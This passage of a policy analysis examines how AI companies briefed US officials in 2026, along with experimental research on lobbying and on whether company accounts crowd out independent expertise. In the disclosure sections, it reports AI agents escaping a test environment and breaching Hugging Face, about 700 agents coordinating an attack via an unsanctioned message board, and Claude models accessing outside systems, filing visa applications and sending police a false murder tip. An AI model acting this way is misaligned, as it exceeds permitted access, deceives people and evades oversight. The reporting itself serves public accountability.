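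The controls were not necessarily a sensible response. Axios noted that it may be impossible to build safeguards nobody can bypass. If so, a single bypass is weak evidence that a company was careless. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also told Axios that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough, which is a weak safety standard.

In May, the president's allies had objected to any approval process for AI models like the one for medicines. But the Commerce Department had now created what Axios called "effectively" a licensing regime by acting against one company at a time. LeCun, who had seen no reason for alarm in April, compared the ban to outlawing the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). Anthropic's technical staff met with the Commerce Department and the CIA that week, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

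## What companies told and did not tell officials, July to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic warned officials about what its Mythos model could do to other people's systems. In the second half of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, submitted false information through government websites and found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Much of this later news concerned the companies' own failures, which they had less reason to volunteer.

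### Altman's visit to the Senate

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its GPT-5.6 model had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, it got out by finding a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Press reports at the time described a single agent. In August, METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

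On the day of the disclosure, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of public affairs, told reporters that Sam Altman would visit Washington the following week to brief the administration and Congress on the company's next models. Part of the talks would cover the models' effect on work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, on 29 July. He was also due to see Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Altman said he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with senators, but that it was not the focus of that day's meetings. He also said OpenAI had been in "a lot of meetings about what's happening there" (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*).

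The senators already knew about the breach and could have asked about it at length, so Altman was not concealing it. But he had come to talk about new products, which left less time for the breach. His hosts also had a pressing reason to want the details, because the administration was finishing a framework for reviewing the safety of new models and considering an independent regulator to vet them. An escape from OpenAI's own test environment was more relevant to those decisions than the effect of its next models on office work.

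Only Altman has said how much of the talks was about the breach. His remark about "a lot of meetings" suggests that OpenAI may have explained the breach more fully to other officials.

### What senators asked in September

OpenAI published its full technical report on the breach on 26 August, four weeks after Altman's visit. On 10 September Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in response to the company's findings. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that he sent Altman 16 questions, due by 1 October, and asked for a wide range of documents.

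Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from the report. Redactions at least show readers where something is missing, while a senator listening to Altman in July would not have known which details he was leaving out.

On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both senators it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That answered part of Hawley's complaint but did little to meet Van Hollen's request that government experts see the evidence for themselves. METR had investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but Solender and Curi describe the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

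Hawley was not a convert, since he had refused to attend the Senate's first closed AI forum in 2023. His letter to Altman also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. So he was relying on the published report and on public warnings from AI company employees, not on anything executives had told him privately.

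### Break-ins that Anthropic had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the day after Altman's meetings, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left a connection open. GovTech reported that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had detected the activity at the time.

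In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company did not know about it in April, so officials who heard about Mythos that month did not learn that an Anthropic model had already broken into a real system.

Milgrom's advice to assume the worst about anything a speaker leaves out is hard to apply to these briefings, because a company that doesn't mention an incident may be hiding it or may never have looked for it. Officials will be unfair to some companies if they treat both kinds of silence alike, but excusing ignorance gives every company a reason not to search its records very hard.

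Officials can ask how a company looked for warning signs. A clear answer would help them distinguish a company that missed the signs from one that saw them and kept quiet. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter to Anthropic in which House members repeated a question from 10 August that the company's reply had not addressed. They asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm, had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

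Anthropic then searched much more widely. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and a review by Claude of the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity."

That wording did not rule out less serious cases, and a month later Anthropic reported some. A government statement dates the discovery of these cases to late September, so there is no evidence that Anthropic knew of them when it published the assessment. But an official who took the wording to mean there were no other cases would have been wrong.

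### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September Dario Amodei had lunch at the White House with President Trump, members of the Cabinet, House Speaker Mike Johnson and other executives, including Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. The lunch followed a weekend of headlines about AI mishaps and breaches in the public sector. The day before, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the visitors were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded."

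President Trump and the executives signed a joint commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) says the commitment lists specific steps and allows that laws might make sense later.

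On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department had not processed any of them and that an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said they had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model behind a homicide tip to a local police department as Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area."

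Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), late on Friday 9 October. It sorts the cases into four groups, including cases in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites and cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The company wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

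### "Hiding the ball"

An administration official later complained to Axios that Amodei had attended the September lunch without mentioning the incidents. "They were hiding the ball," the official said (Curi 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Anthropic responded that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

The charge depends on what Amodei knew on 29 September. In its statement, the government said only that Anthropic discovered the incidents "in late September." If staff found them on the 30th, he had nothing to disclose at the lunch. He could have known for a week if they found them on the 22nd, although they might not have told him straight away.

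Anthropic had a good reason to finish its reviews first, because its hurried search in July had missed the January break-in. But in July it had published what it knew while still investigating, and promised to update the post if details changed. It could also have given officials a provisional warning that it was looking into cases on government websites. The July incidents were more serious, which may explain why Anthropic disclosed them faster, but a president about to sign a commitment on AI safety had an obvious interest in both sets of cases.

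The official's accusation is not conclusive either, because it came from one anonymous person and the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over export controls. In June a source told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages." Given that weekend's headlines, officials could also have asked every executive at the lunch whether their models had interfered with government systems, but published accounts do not say whether anyone asked.

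### What a legal deadline would have changed

Voluntary briefings have no reporting deadline, but state laws set deadlines for reporting what they call critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the largest developers 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

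On the day of the lunch, Warner tried to pass a federal bill that would have required reports within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it. He thought it would give too much authority to the Commerce Department and a new safety board.

Suppose that Anthropic found the incidents on 25 September, a date invented for this comparison, and that each rule was in force and covered them.

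| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary briefing | No limit | No date (Anthropic reported on 8 October) |
| Warner's bill, ordinary incidents | 30 days | 25 October |
| California | 15 days | 10 October |
| New York | 72 hours | 28 September |

Only New York's deadline would have produced a report before the lunch. Anthropic would have met the other two by reporting when it did.

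The two state laws probably would not have covered these incidents, however. California's definition is mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Twenty bogus visa applications fall far short of that. Even the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, since nobody was hurt. California's reports also go to the state's emergency services office, so the White House might not have heard promptly about an incident that did qualify.

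A legal duty to report still makes a company's silence more informative than voluntary briefings do. When officials know that a company must report certain incidents or pay a fine, the absence of a report gives them some reason to believe there were none. But a company cannot report something it has not found. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in, and a 72-hour limit that began at discovery would not have shortened that.

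On 9 October the administration tried to impose its own duty on AI companies by announcement. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear what penalties companies would face for not complying. Later in October, the industry was still asking for clearer rules on what to report.

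### Distrust of executives in October

By late October, lawmakers in both parties were openly impatient with AI executives. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans." Moreno, who had met Altman in July, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary." Ro Khanna again warned against leaving public safety decisions to billionaires. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

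None of the four accused a company of withholding information. Curtis and Moreno disliked how executives talked about AI in public, Khanna objected to how much executives were allowed to decide, and Murphy was talking about how to win votes shortly before the midterm elections. The omission at the September lunch angered the administration official but does not explain the wider loss of patience.

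Anthropic had also confused people in Washington with a proposal for an AI safety bill. It would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. A senior policy official at Anthropic then backed away from parts of the proposal. The company maintained that it opposed overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replaced them.

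Officials were also suspicious of when the companies released bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI often published on Friday nights and at weekends, and regulators told Curi they could not tell whether the companies were trying to limit press coverage or their teams were just inexperienced.

More scepticism was overdue if it led officials to ask harder questions. But officials were also giving executives conflicting instructions. The task force wanted them to disclose every incident immediately, while Moreno wanted less alarming talk. An executive who heeded Moreno's complaint might say less about danger in private as well as in public, and officials would then know less than before.

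### The weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had told officials in confidence about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

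Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

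The public had to take most of this on trust, and many people struggled to judge how worried to be. On 30 November, Anthropic published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. On 2 December, the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, but the three agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin's price plunged. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch to newer methods quickly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid the same confusion.

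Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He would not name the algorithms (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse had no AI model to sell, so his statement is better evidence than the companies' own claims. It is not clear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the NSA, so the two governments may be relying on a single check.

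### Why experts can check a secret result

Experts can often verify a mathematical discovery without trusting the person who reports it. For example, some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. The companies have not said whether their discoveries concern this problem, but it shows how a check can work. A government expert picks two primes, such as 83 and 97, and gives the company only their product, 8,051. If the company returns two primes, the expert can confirm the answer by multiplying them. In a real test, the numbers would have hundreds of digits, so nobody could find the answer by luck.

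A test in which the official's expert chooses the problems, and sets as many as they like, avoids the main weakness of a product demonstration. It can also take place in a secure room, without revealing anything to the public. The company's wish to impress officials does not affect whether an answer is correct.

Other discoveries are harder to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the company's cryptography research in July, contrasts an attack on a weaker version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, with a faster way to attack AES, a standard encryption method. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours, so Anthropic could send the code to anyone, who could run it and see that it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. A computer-checked proof can help verify the AES result, but human experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.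 The NSA employs many such experts, so it is much better able to check a result like this than most of the officials who have received private briefings on AI.

When a company does not tell officials about an incident, experts have nothing to test, and even excellent investigators need a name, a date or at least a suspicion before they can start. The State Department had 20 false visa applications in its own files, but no apparent reason to search for them among the millions it receives.

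The companies also had more to gain from reporting the cryptographic weaknesses than from reporting that a model had sent the police a false murder tip. The tip was only embarrassing, while finding new flaws in the internet's defences made a model look impressive as well as dangerous. There is some further reason to believe the companies took the weaknesses seriously, because both moved up the switch of their own systems to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show.

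Checking the mathematics cannot show whether the companies reported everything they found or how quickly they reported it. They have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries from the public. The government knows when it received the reports, but unless it has seen the companies' internal records, it has only their word that they reported promptly.

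## What experiments show about briefing and lobbying politicians

An experiment can show what politicians would have believed without a briefing, because researchers choose at random who receives one and compare them with the rest. None of the cases from 2017 to 2026 allows this comparison. Political scientists and economists have run several such experiments, but on veterans' benefits, college funding, preschools and taxes, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

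### Briefings from a neutral source

The trial most like a private briefing took place in a state legislature in the southern United States, where Zelizer (2018, *Legislating while Learning*) worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of members from both parties. He picked 16 bills on veterans' affairs and 76 legislators. For each legislator he drew four of the bills at random and explained them in a one-to-one meeting, with a short research report on each. He then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored by publicly adding their names in support.

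Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had explained to them and 8.1% of those he had not. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is large relative to 8.1%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten points.

One bill contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing criticized it. Support for the bill in the final vote was 17 points lower among the legislators he had briefed, even though the sponsor had fixed the error by then, so they were not just rewarding him for his attention. This figure is less reliable than the main result because it comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out after the fact.

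Zelizer's briefings had little competition, since none of the state's 737 organisations with registered lobbyists represented veterans and the lower house had no committee for veterans' affairs. The briefings also worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support other bills by the same sponsors, which is consistent with Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help to allies.

Using this trial and a second one a year later, Zelizer estimated that sharing an office suite with a briefed colleague had nearly 80% as much effect on a politician as a direct briefing. A dinner may therefore influence more politicians than attend it.

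### The same facts from a lobbyist

Zelizer wanted nothing from the legislators, but *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested what happens when the speaker does want something. In 2016 the researchers returned to the same legislature with the caucus staffer from the earlier trial and a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans' causes. The two gave the same information in person to different, randomly chosen legislators.

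The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, but the estimated effect of his briefings was a 1.2-point fall in support, which is indistinguishable from zero. The staffer's estimated effect was a rise of 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could also be zero. That estimate adjusts for the fact that, by chance, his list included more than its share of two popular bills. Before the adjustment, the difference was larger, with legislators cosponsoring 26.7% of the bills on his list, against 16.3% in the control group.

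Camp and colleagues suggest that a nonpartisan staffer has more credibility than an outside advocate. This is plausible, especially given Zelizer's earlier result, but their trial alone does not establish it. The gap between the two men is about five points, which could easily arise by chance. Because the trial had only one staffer and one advocate, it also cannot separate the effect of a person's job from the effect of their manner.

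Their other three trials took place in a northern state and each included about 200 legislators. Professional lobbyists for colleges emailed the legislators facts about education funding and asked for supportive tweets. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive facts about particular programmes. The emails had no detectable effect, but hardly anyone in any group tweeted, and some legislators may never have read the message.

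All four trials began after the bills were drafted. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding which problems to work on. Most of the AI briefings took place at that stage.

### Research findings and Brazilian mayors

Zelizer and his co-authors measured whether politicians gave public support, which they can do without changing their minds. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured beliefs directly. They asked 764 Brazilian local officials, about half of them mayors, how much a preschool programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each official then had the chance to learn the result of a study from another country and gave a new estimate.

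On average, officials put about two-thirds of the weight on their original estimate and one-third on the study. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.1 would move to about 0.3. For scale, a year of high school in Brazil corresponds to a gain of about 0.2. But some 28% of the officials did not change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the study's result.

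Officials trusted larger studies more, but not by enough. A Colombian study had 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian study 11 times as much weight, relative to their own views, as the Jamaican one, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

These changes were measured within minutes, so Hjort and colleagues ran a second trial to see whether information had lasting effects. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. When they telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, about 32% of those in the control group used reminders. They estimated that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

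That estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and the invitation itself raised the use of reminders by about four points. But beliefs about the letters were more accurate in the municipalities of mayors who attended, even among tax officials who had not attended themselves, so the mayors seem to have passed on what they learned.

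Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that recommending the letters without presenting evidence might have worked as well.

### Good news and uncertain results

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked for specific errors in how people respond to evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mostly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

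Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, assigning probabilities to a range of results. They then saw invented study results, randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had predicted and precise or imprecise. Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Together, the two errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, with a margin of error 31% too narrow.

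Policymakers made these errors about as much as researchers did. But they started out expecting larger effects and were more confident in those expectations, despite knowing less about the programmes.

Hjort and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials favoured good news, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's finding. Vivalt and Coville had the cleaner test because they could set each result relative to what the person had predicted, whereas the Brazilian officials saw real findings. Both teams found that people neglect the precision of results, so that conclusion is safer to apply to AI.

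Vivalt and Coville also found a partial remedy, which is to show people the sample size instead of an equivalent margin of error. People then responded more sensibly to how precise a result was. An official is therefore likely to learn more from "three successes in ten attempts", as AISI reported for Mythos, than from "30%" with a margin of error.

### Access, dinners and connections

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether campaign donations help people get meetings with officials, which companies need in order to brief them privately. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available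 three to four times as often when told the visitors were donors.

In Kalla and Broockman's trial, only 2.4% of offices offered ordinary constituents a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a press account on Election Law Blog. The donors in the trial were not rich or famous (Scholars Strategy Network, 2016), so large donors may get much better access. Kalla and Broockman could not tell why donors got better treatment. Offices may have hoped for money, or expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. The trial also did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

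The setting of a meeting may matter too. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which a lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group for a meeting in their offices, invited another to a local restaurant and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media. The restaurant group did so over 25 percentage points more often than either other group, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. Camp and colleagues cite a 12-point effect for the same study. The larger figure may count only people who came to a meeting.

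Even 12 points would be a bigger effect than Zelizer's, which suggests that the critics of Altman's dinner with House members had reason to worry about the setting. But a guest may post a message as a favour to a pleasant host without changing their mind. The restaurant meetings were also least effective with legislators whose views were far from the lobbyist's.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi used federal lobbying records, rather than an experiment, to study what lobbyists sell. They found that when politicians move to a committee on a different subject, such as from health to defence, lobbyists connected to them tend to start lobbying on the new subject too. A lobbyist who sold only expertise in health would have kept lobbying on health. They also found that politicians of both parties listen to some experts,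 but that connections earned lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did.

AI executives are unusual in having both a lot of knowledge about new models that nobody outside their companies has and easy access to politicians, who want to meet them. Anna Eshoo invited Altman to Congress, so he did not need a donation to get in. Hired lobbyists often have to specialise in either knowledge or access, so evidence about them may understate how much influence the head of a frontier developer can have.

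### Applying the trials to AI

About 42% of the officials said their municipality had run a similar preschool programme, and this prior knowledge helps to explain why they gave their own views so much weight. Politicians generally know far less about AI, so their views on it should be easier to change.

The simple model that Hjort and colleagues use as a benchmark gives an idea of how much easier. In that model, the weight a person puts on new information is

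weight = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the person's original belief, a measure of how unsure they are, and N is the variance of the new evidence. A weight of one-third means that N is twice V. If another official is twice as unsure, their variance is four times as large, and the weight rises to 4 / (4 + 2), or two-thirds. The same study would move this official twice as far from the same starting point.

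The speaker's interest can have the opposite effect by making officials suspicious. The legislators in Camp and colleagues' trials knew what the lobbyists wanted and seem to have discounted what they heard. Officials may treat an AI executive's claims similarly, as Trump's advisers did when they talked about sorting sense from nonsense in Amodei's warnings. But several senators who met Altman in 2023 came away trusting him. The trials do not show whether unfamiliarity or suspicion has the larger effect when both are present.

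The trials are also a poor guide to how politicians respond to forecasts. Zelizer explained bills that legislators could read, and the mayors heard about completed studies. Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos is closer to these cases than Altman's prediction of AGI is. Politicians in the trials also had to do very little, such as sign a bill or send some letters. A briefing might well be enough to get a Treasury secretary to call a meeting with banks, but not to get Congress to set up a licensing agency.

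### A trial of AI briefings

A legislature could test AI briefings by offering each participating office one from a frontier developer and one from an independent evaluator, in random order.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record beliefs | Record beliefs |
| 2 | Company briefing | Independent briefing |
| 3 | Record beliefs | Record beliefs |
| 4 | Independent briefing | Company briefing |
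| 5 | Record beliefs, and again six months later | Record beliefs, and again six months later |

At step 3, the difference between the groups shows how the company's effect on beliefs compares with the evaluator's. By step 5 everyone has heard both briefings, so any remaining difference comes from the order. That comparison would test Margaret Mitchell's complaint that Congress should have asked the companies last because members were now "primed". If offices that heard the company first were more likely to skip the second briefing, that would be direct evidence of crowding out.

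The questions should be ones whose answers will become known. For example, officials could estimate the probability that any model will pass a particular test within six months, and how often the best current model fails it. Researchers could then see which briefing made officials more accurate and which changed their answers more. A third group could hear a neutral staff member give the company's presentation, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of who presents it.

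Because colleagues influence each other, researchers should randomly assign whole offices rather than individuals. Suppose that changes in officials' answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, researchers would need only about 63 independent offices in each. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 in each, and the two groups together would include nearly every office in Congress.

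Getting honest answers might be harder. Zelizer found legislators more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know, and Vivalt and Coville decided against paying for correct answers because policymakers might fear getting them wrong. Officials could answer privately on a tablet, as they did in Brazil, with a promise that nobody would publish individual results. Companies might also be more careful than usual because they would know that researchers were watching.

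There are too few presidents and prime ministers to run this trial on them, but an aide could ask a leader to estimate a few probabilities before and after a meeting with an AI executive. Without a comparison group, this would not prove that the executive caused any change. But if an aide had done it before and after Altman's call with Trump in January 2025, there would be a record of whether Trump's expectations about AGI changed.

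## Whether company accounts crowded out independent ones

Critics who say companies crowded out independent accounts of AI make three different complaints. One is that companies took up time officials would otherwise have given to independent experts. Another is that officials heard from both but deferred to the companies. The broadest is that governments never built expertise of their own, while outside researchers came to depend on company money and access.

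| Complaint | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Companies took officials' time | Independent experts got fewer meetings, or more refusals, as company meetings increased |
| Officials deferred to companies | Officials sided with companies where independent evidence disagreed, and gave the company's account as their reason |
| Independent expertise never developed, or became dependent | A government decided against hiring experts because companies had the subject covered, or researchers changed or withheld findings to keep company support |

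Critics most often point to the large number of meetings that companies get, which is not enough to establish any of the three.

### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts from the European Union and Britain. The interviewer showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy, then asked which mattered most for AI.

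| Channel | Interviews that raised it | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Paying for research centres, which affects what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
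| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies sending comments to a standards agency |

These counts summarize experts' opinions and don't measure influence, so a channel mentioned in 15 interviews may have less effect than one mentioned in four. Agenda-setting is also a broad category that covers much of what a company might say to an official. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose experts with different politics and backgrounds, but they approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies could not give their side.

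Some interviewees described something close to deference. An expert at a technical research organisation said governments are "often very deferential to industry", particularly when companies appear to agree with one another. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know more of them than anyone else, and compared arguing with them to disputing the military's statistics with the military.

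A British expert thought such arguments could also exclude other groups by turning a political question into a technical one. A union official might be invited to a meeting about AI and jobs, for example, but have little to say if the discussion is about how much computing power should trigger a safety test. Company accounts could then crowd out others even if the guest list were balanced.

Researchers have also tried to count signs of capture in news reports, but the results depend heavily on judgement. Two members of Birhane and colleagues' team independently read each of 100 articles. They identified exactly the same capture mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

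### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies and their trade groups employ most of the people who lobby on AI in Washington. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for *Generative Influence* and found 3,570 people who had lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many lobbyists work for several clients. When each is counted once per client, companies and trade groups hired 5,016, while unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients hired 1,094, or 18% of the total.

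Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI. They argue that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their counts cannot show this. The counts include anyone who mentioned one of these subjects at least once in a year. The five biggest employers of these lobbyists were the US Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft, Meta, the tax software company Intuit, and Amazon. Many of the lobbyists therefore worked for businesses that use AI, whose interests often differ from those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

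The same figures give some reason to doubt that companies displaced other lobbyists. Clients of all kinds hired 1,672 lobbyists in 2022, so the number working for non-corporate clients could have fallen by 2025 only if it had made up more than about two-thirds of that total. In an earlier Public Citizen count, which Wei and colleagues cite, industry's share was 85% in 2023. If that is roughly comparable with the 82% in 2025, industry's share hardly changed, while the number of non-corporate lobbyists about doubled in two years, from around 530 to 1,094. Officials' working hours did not double, so it probably became harder for everyone to get a meeting.

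Spending on AI lobbying also reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months.

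US lobbying disclosures give only a rough idea of who heard from a company, and they do not record what anyone said. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million between April and June, mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. Its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. During those months, the government was deciding how to respond to Mythos.

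One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. The figure comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act that year, so companies had an unusually strong reason to ask for meetings. A single year's figure also cannot show whether campaigners and academics got more of the Commission's time before the companies arrived.

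Neither city publishes a list of the meetings officials refused. Such a list would be much better evidence of displacement, because it would show whether officials turned away independent experts while meeting with executives.

### Who supplies evidence when anyone can write in

Companies have much less of an advantage when a regulator invites comments from the public. Tran and colleagues found that university comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and government bodies cited about 2.2 times as many. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did.

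Businesses still sent more of the comments than any other group, 709 out of 2,664. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies did. Regulators therefore receive some of industry's evidence through trade associations rather than directly from companies.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of a comment's usefulness. A developer could describe a flaw in its own unreleased model without citing anything, and this might be the most valuable comment a regulator received. Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so their results mainly describe organisations with the time to write at length.

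Regulators may not act on the evidence they receive, either. Tran and colleagues review earlier research in which businesses and other well-resourced commenters had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Independent experts were able to submit evidence to AI regulators, but it is less clear how often they changed a decision.

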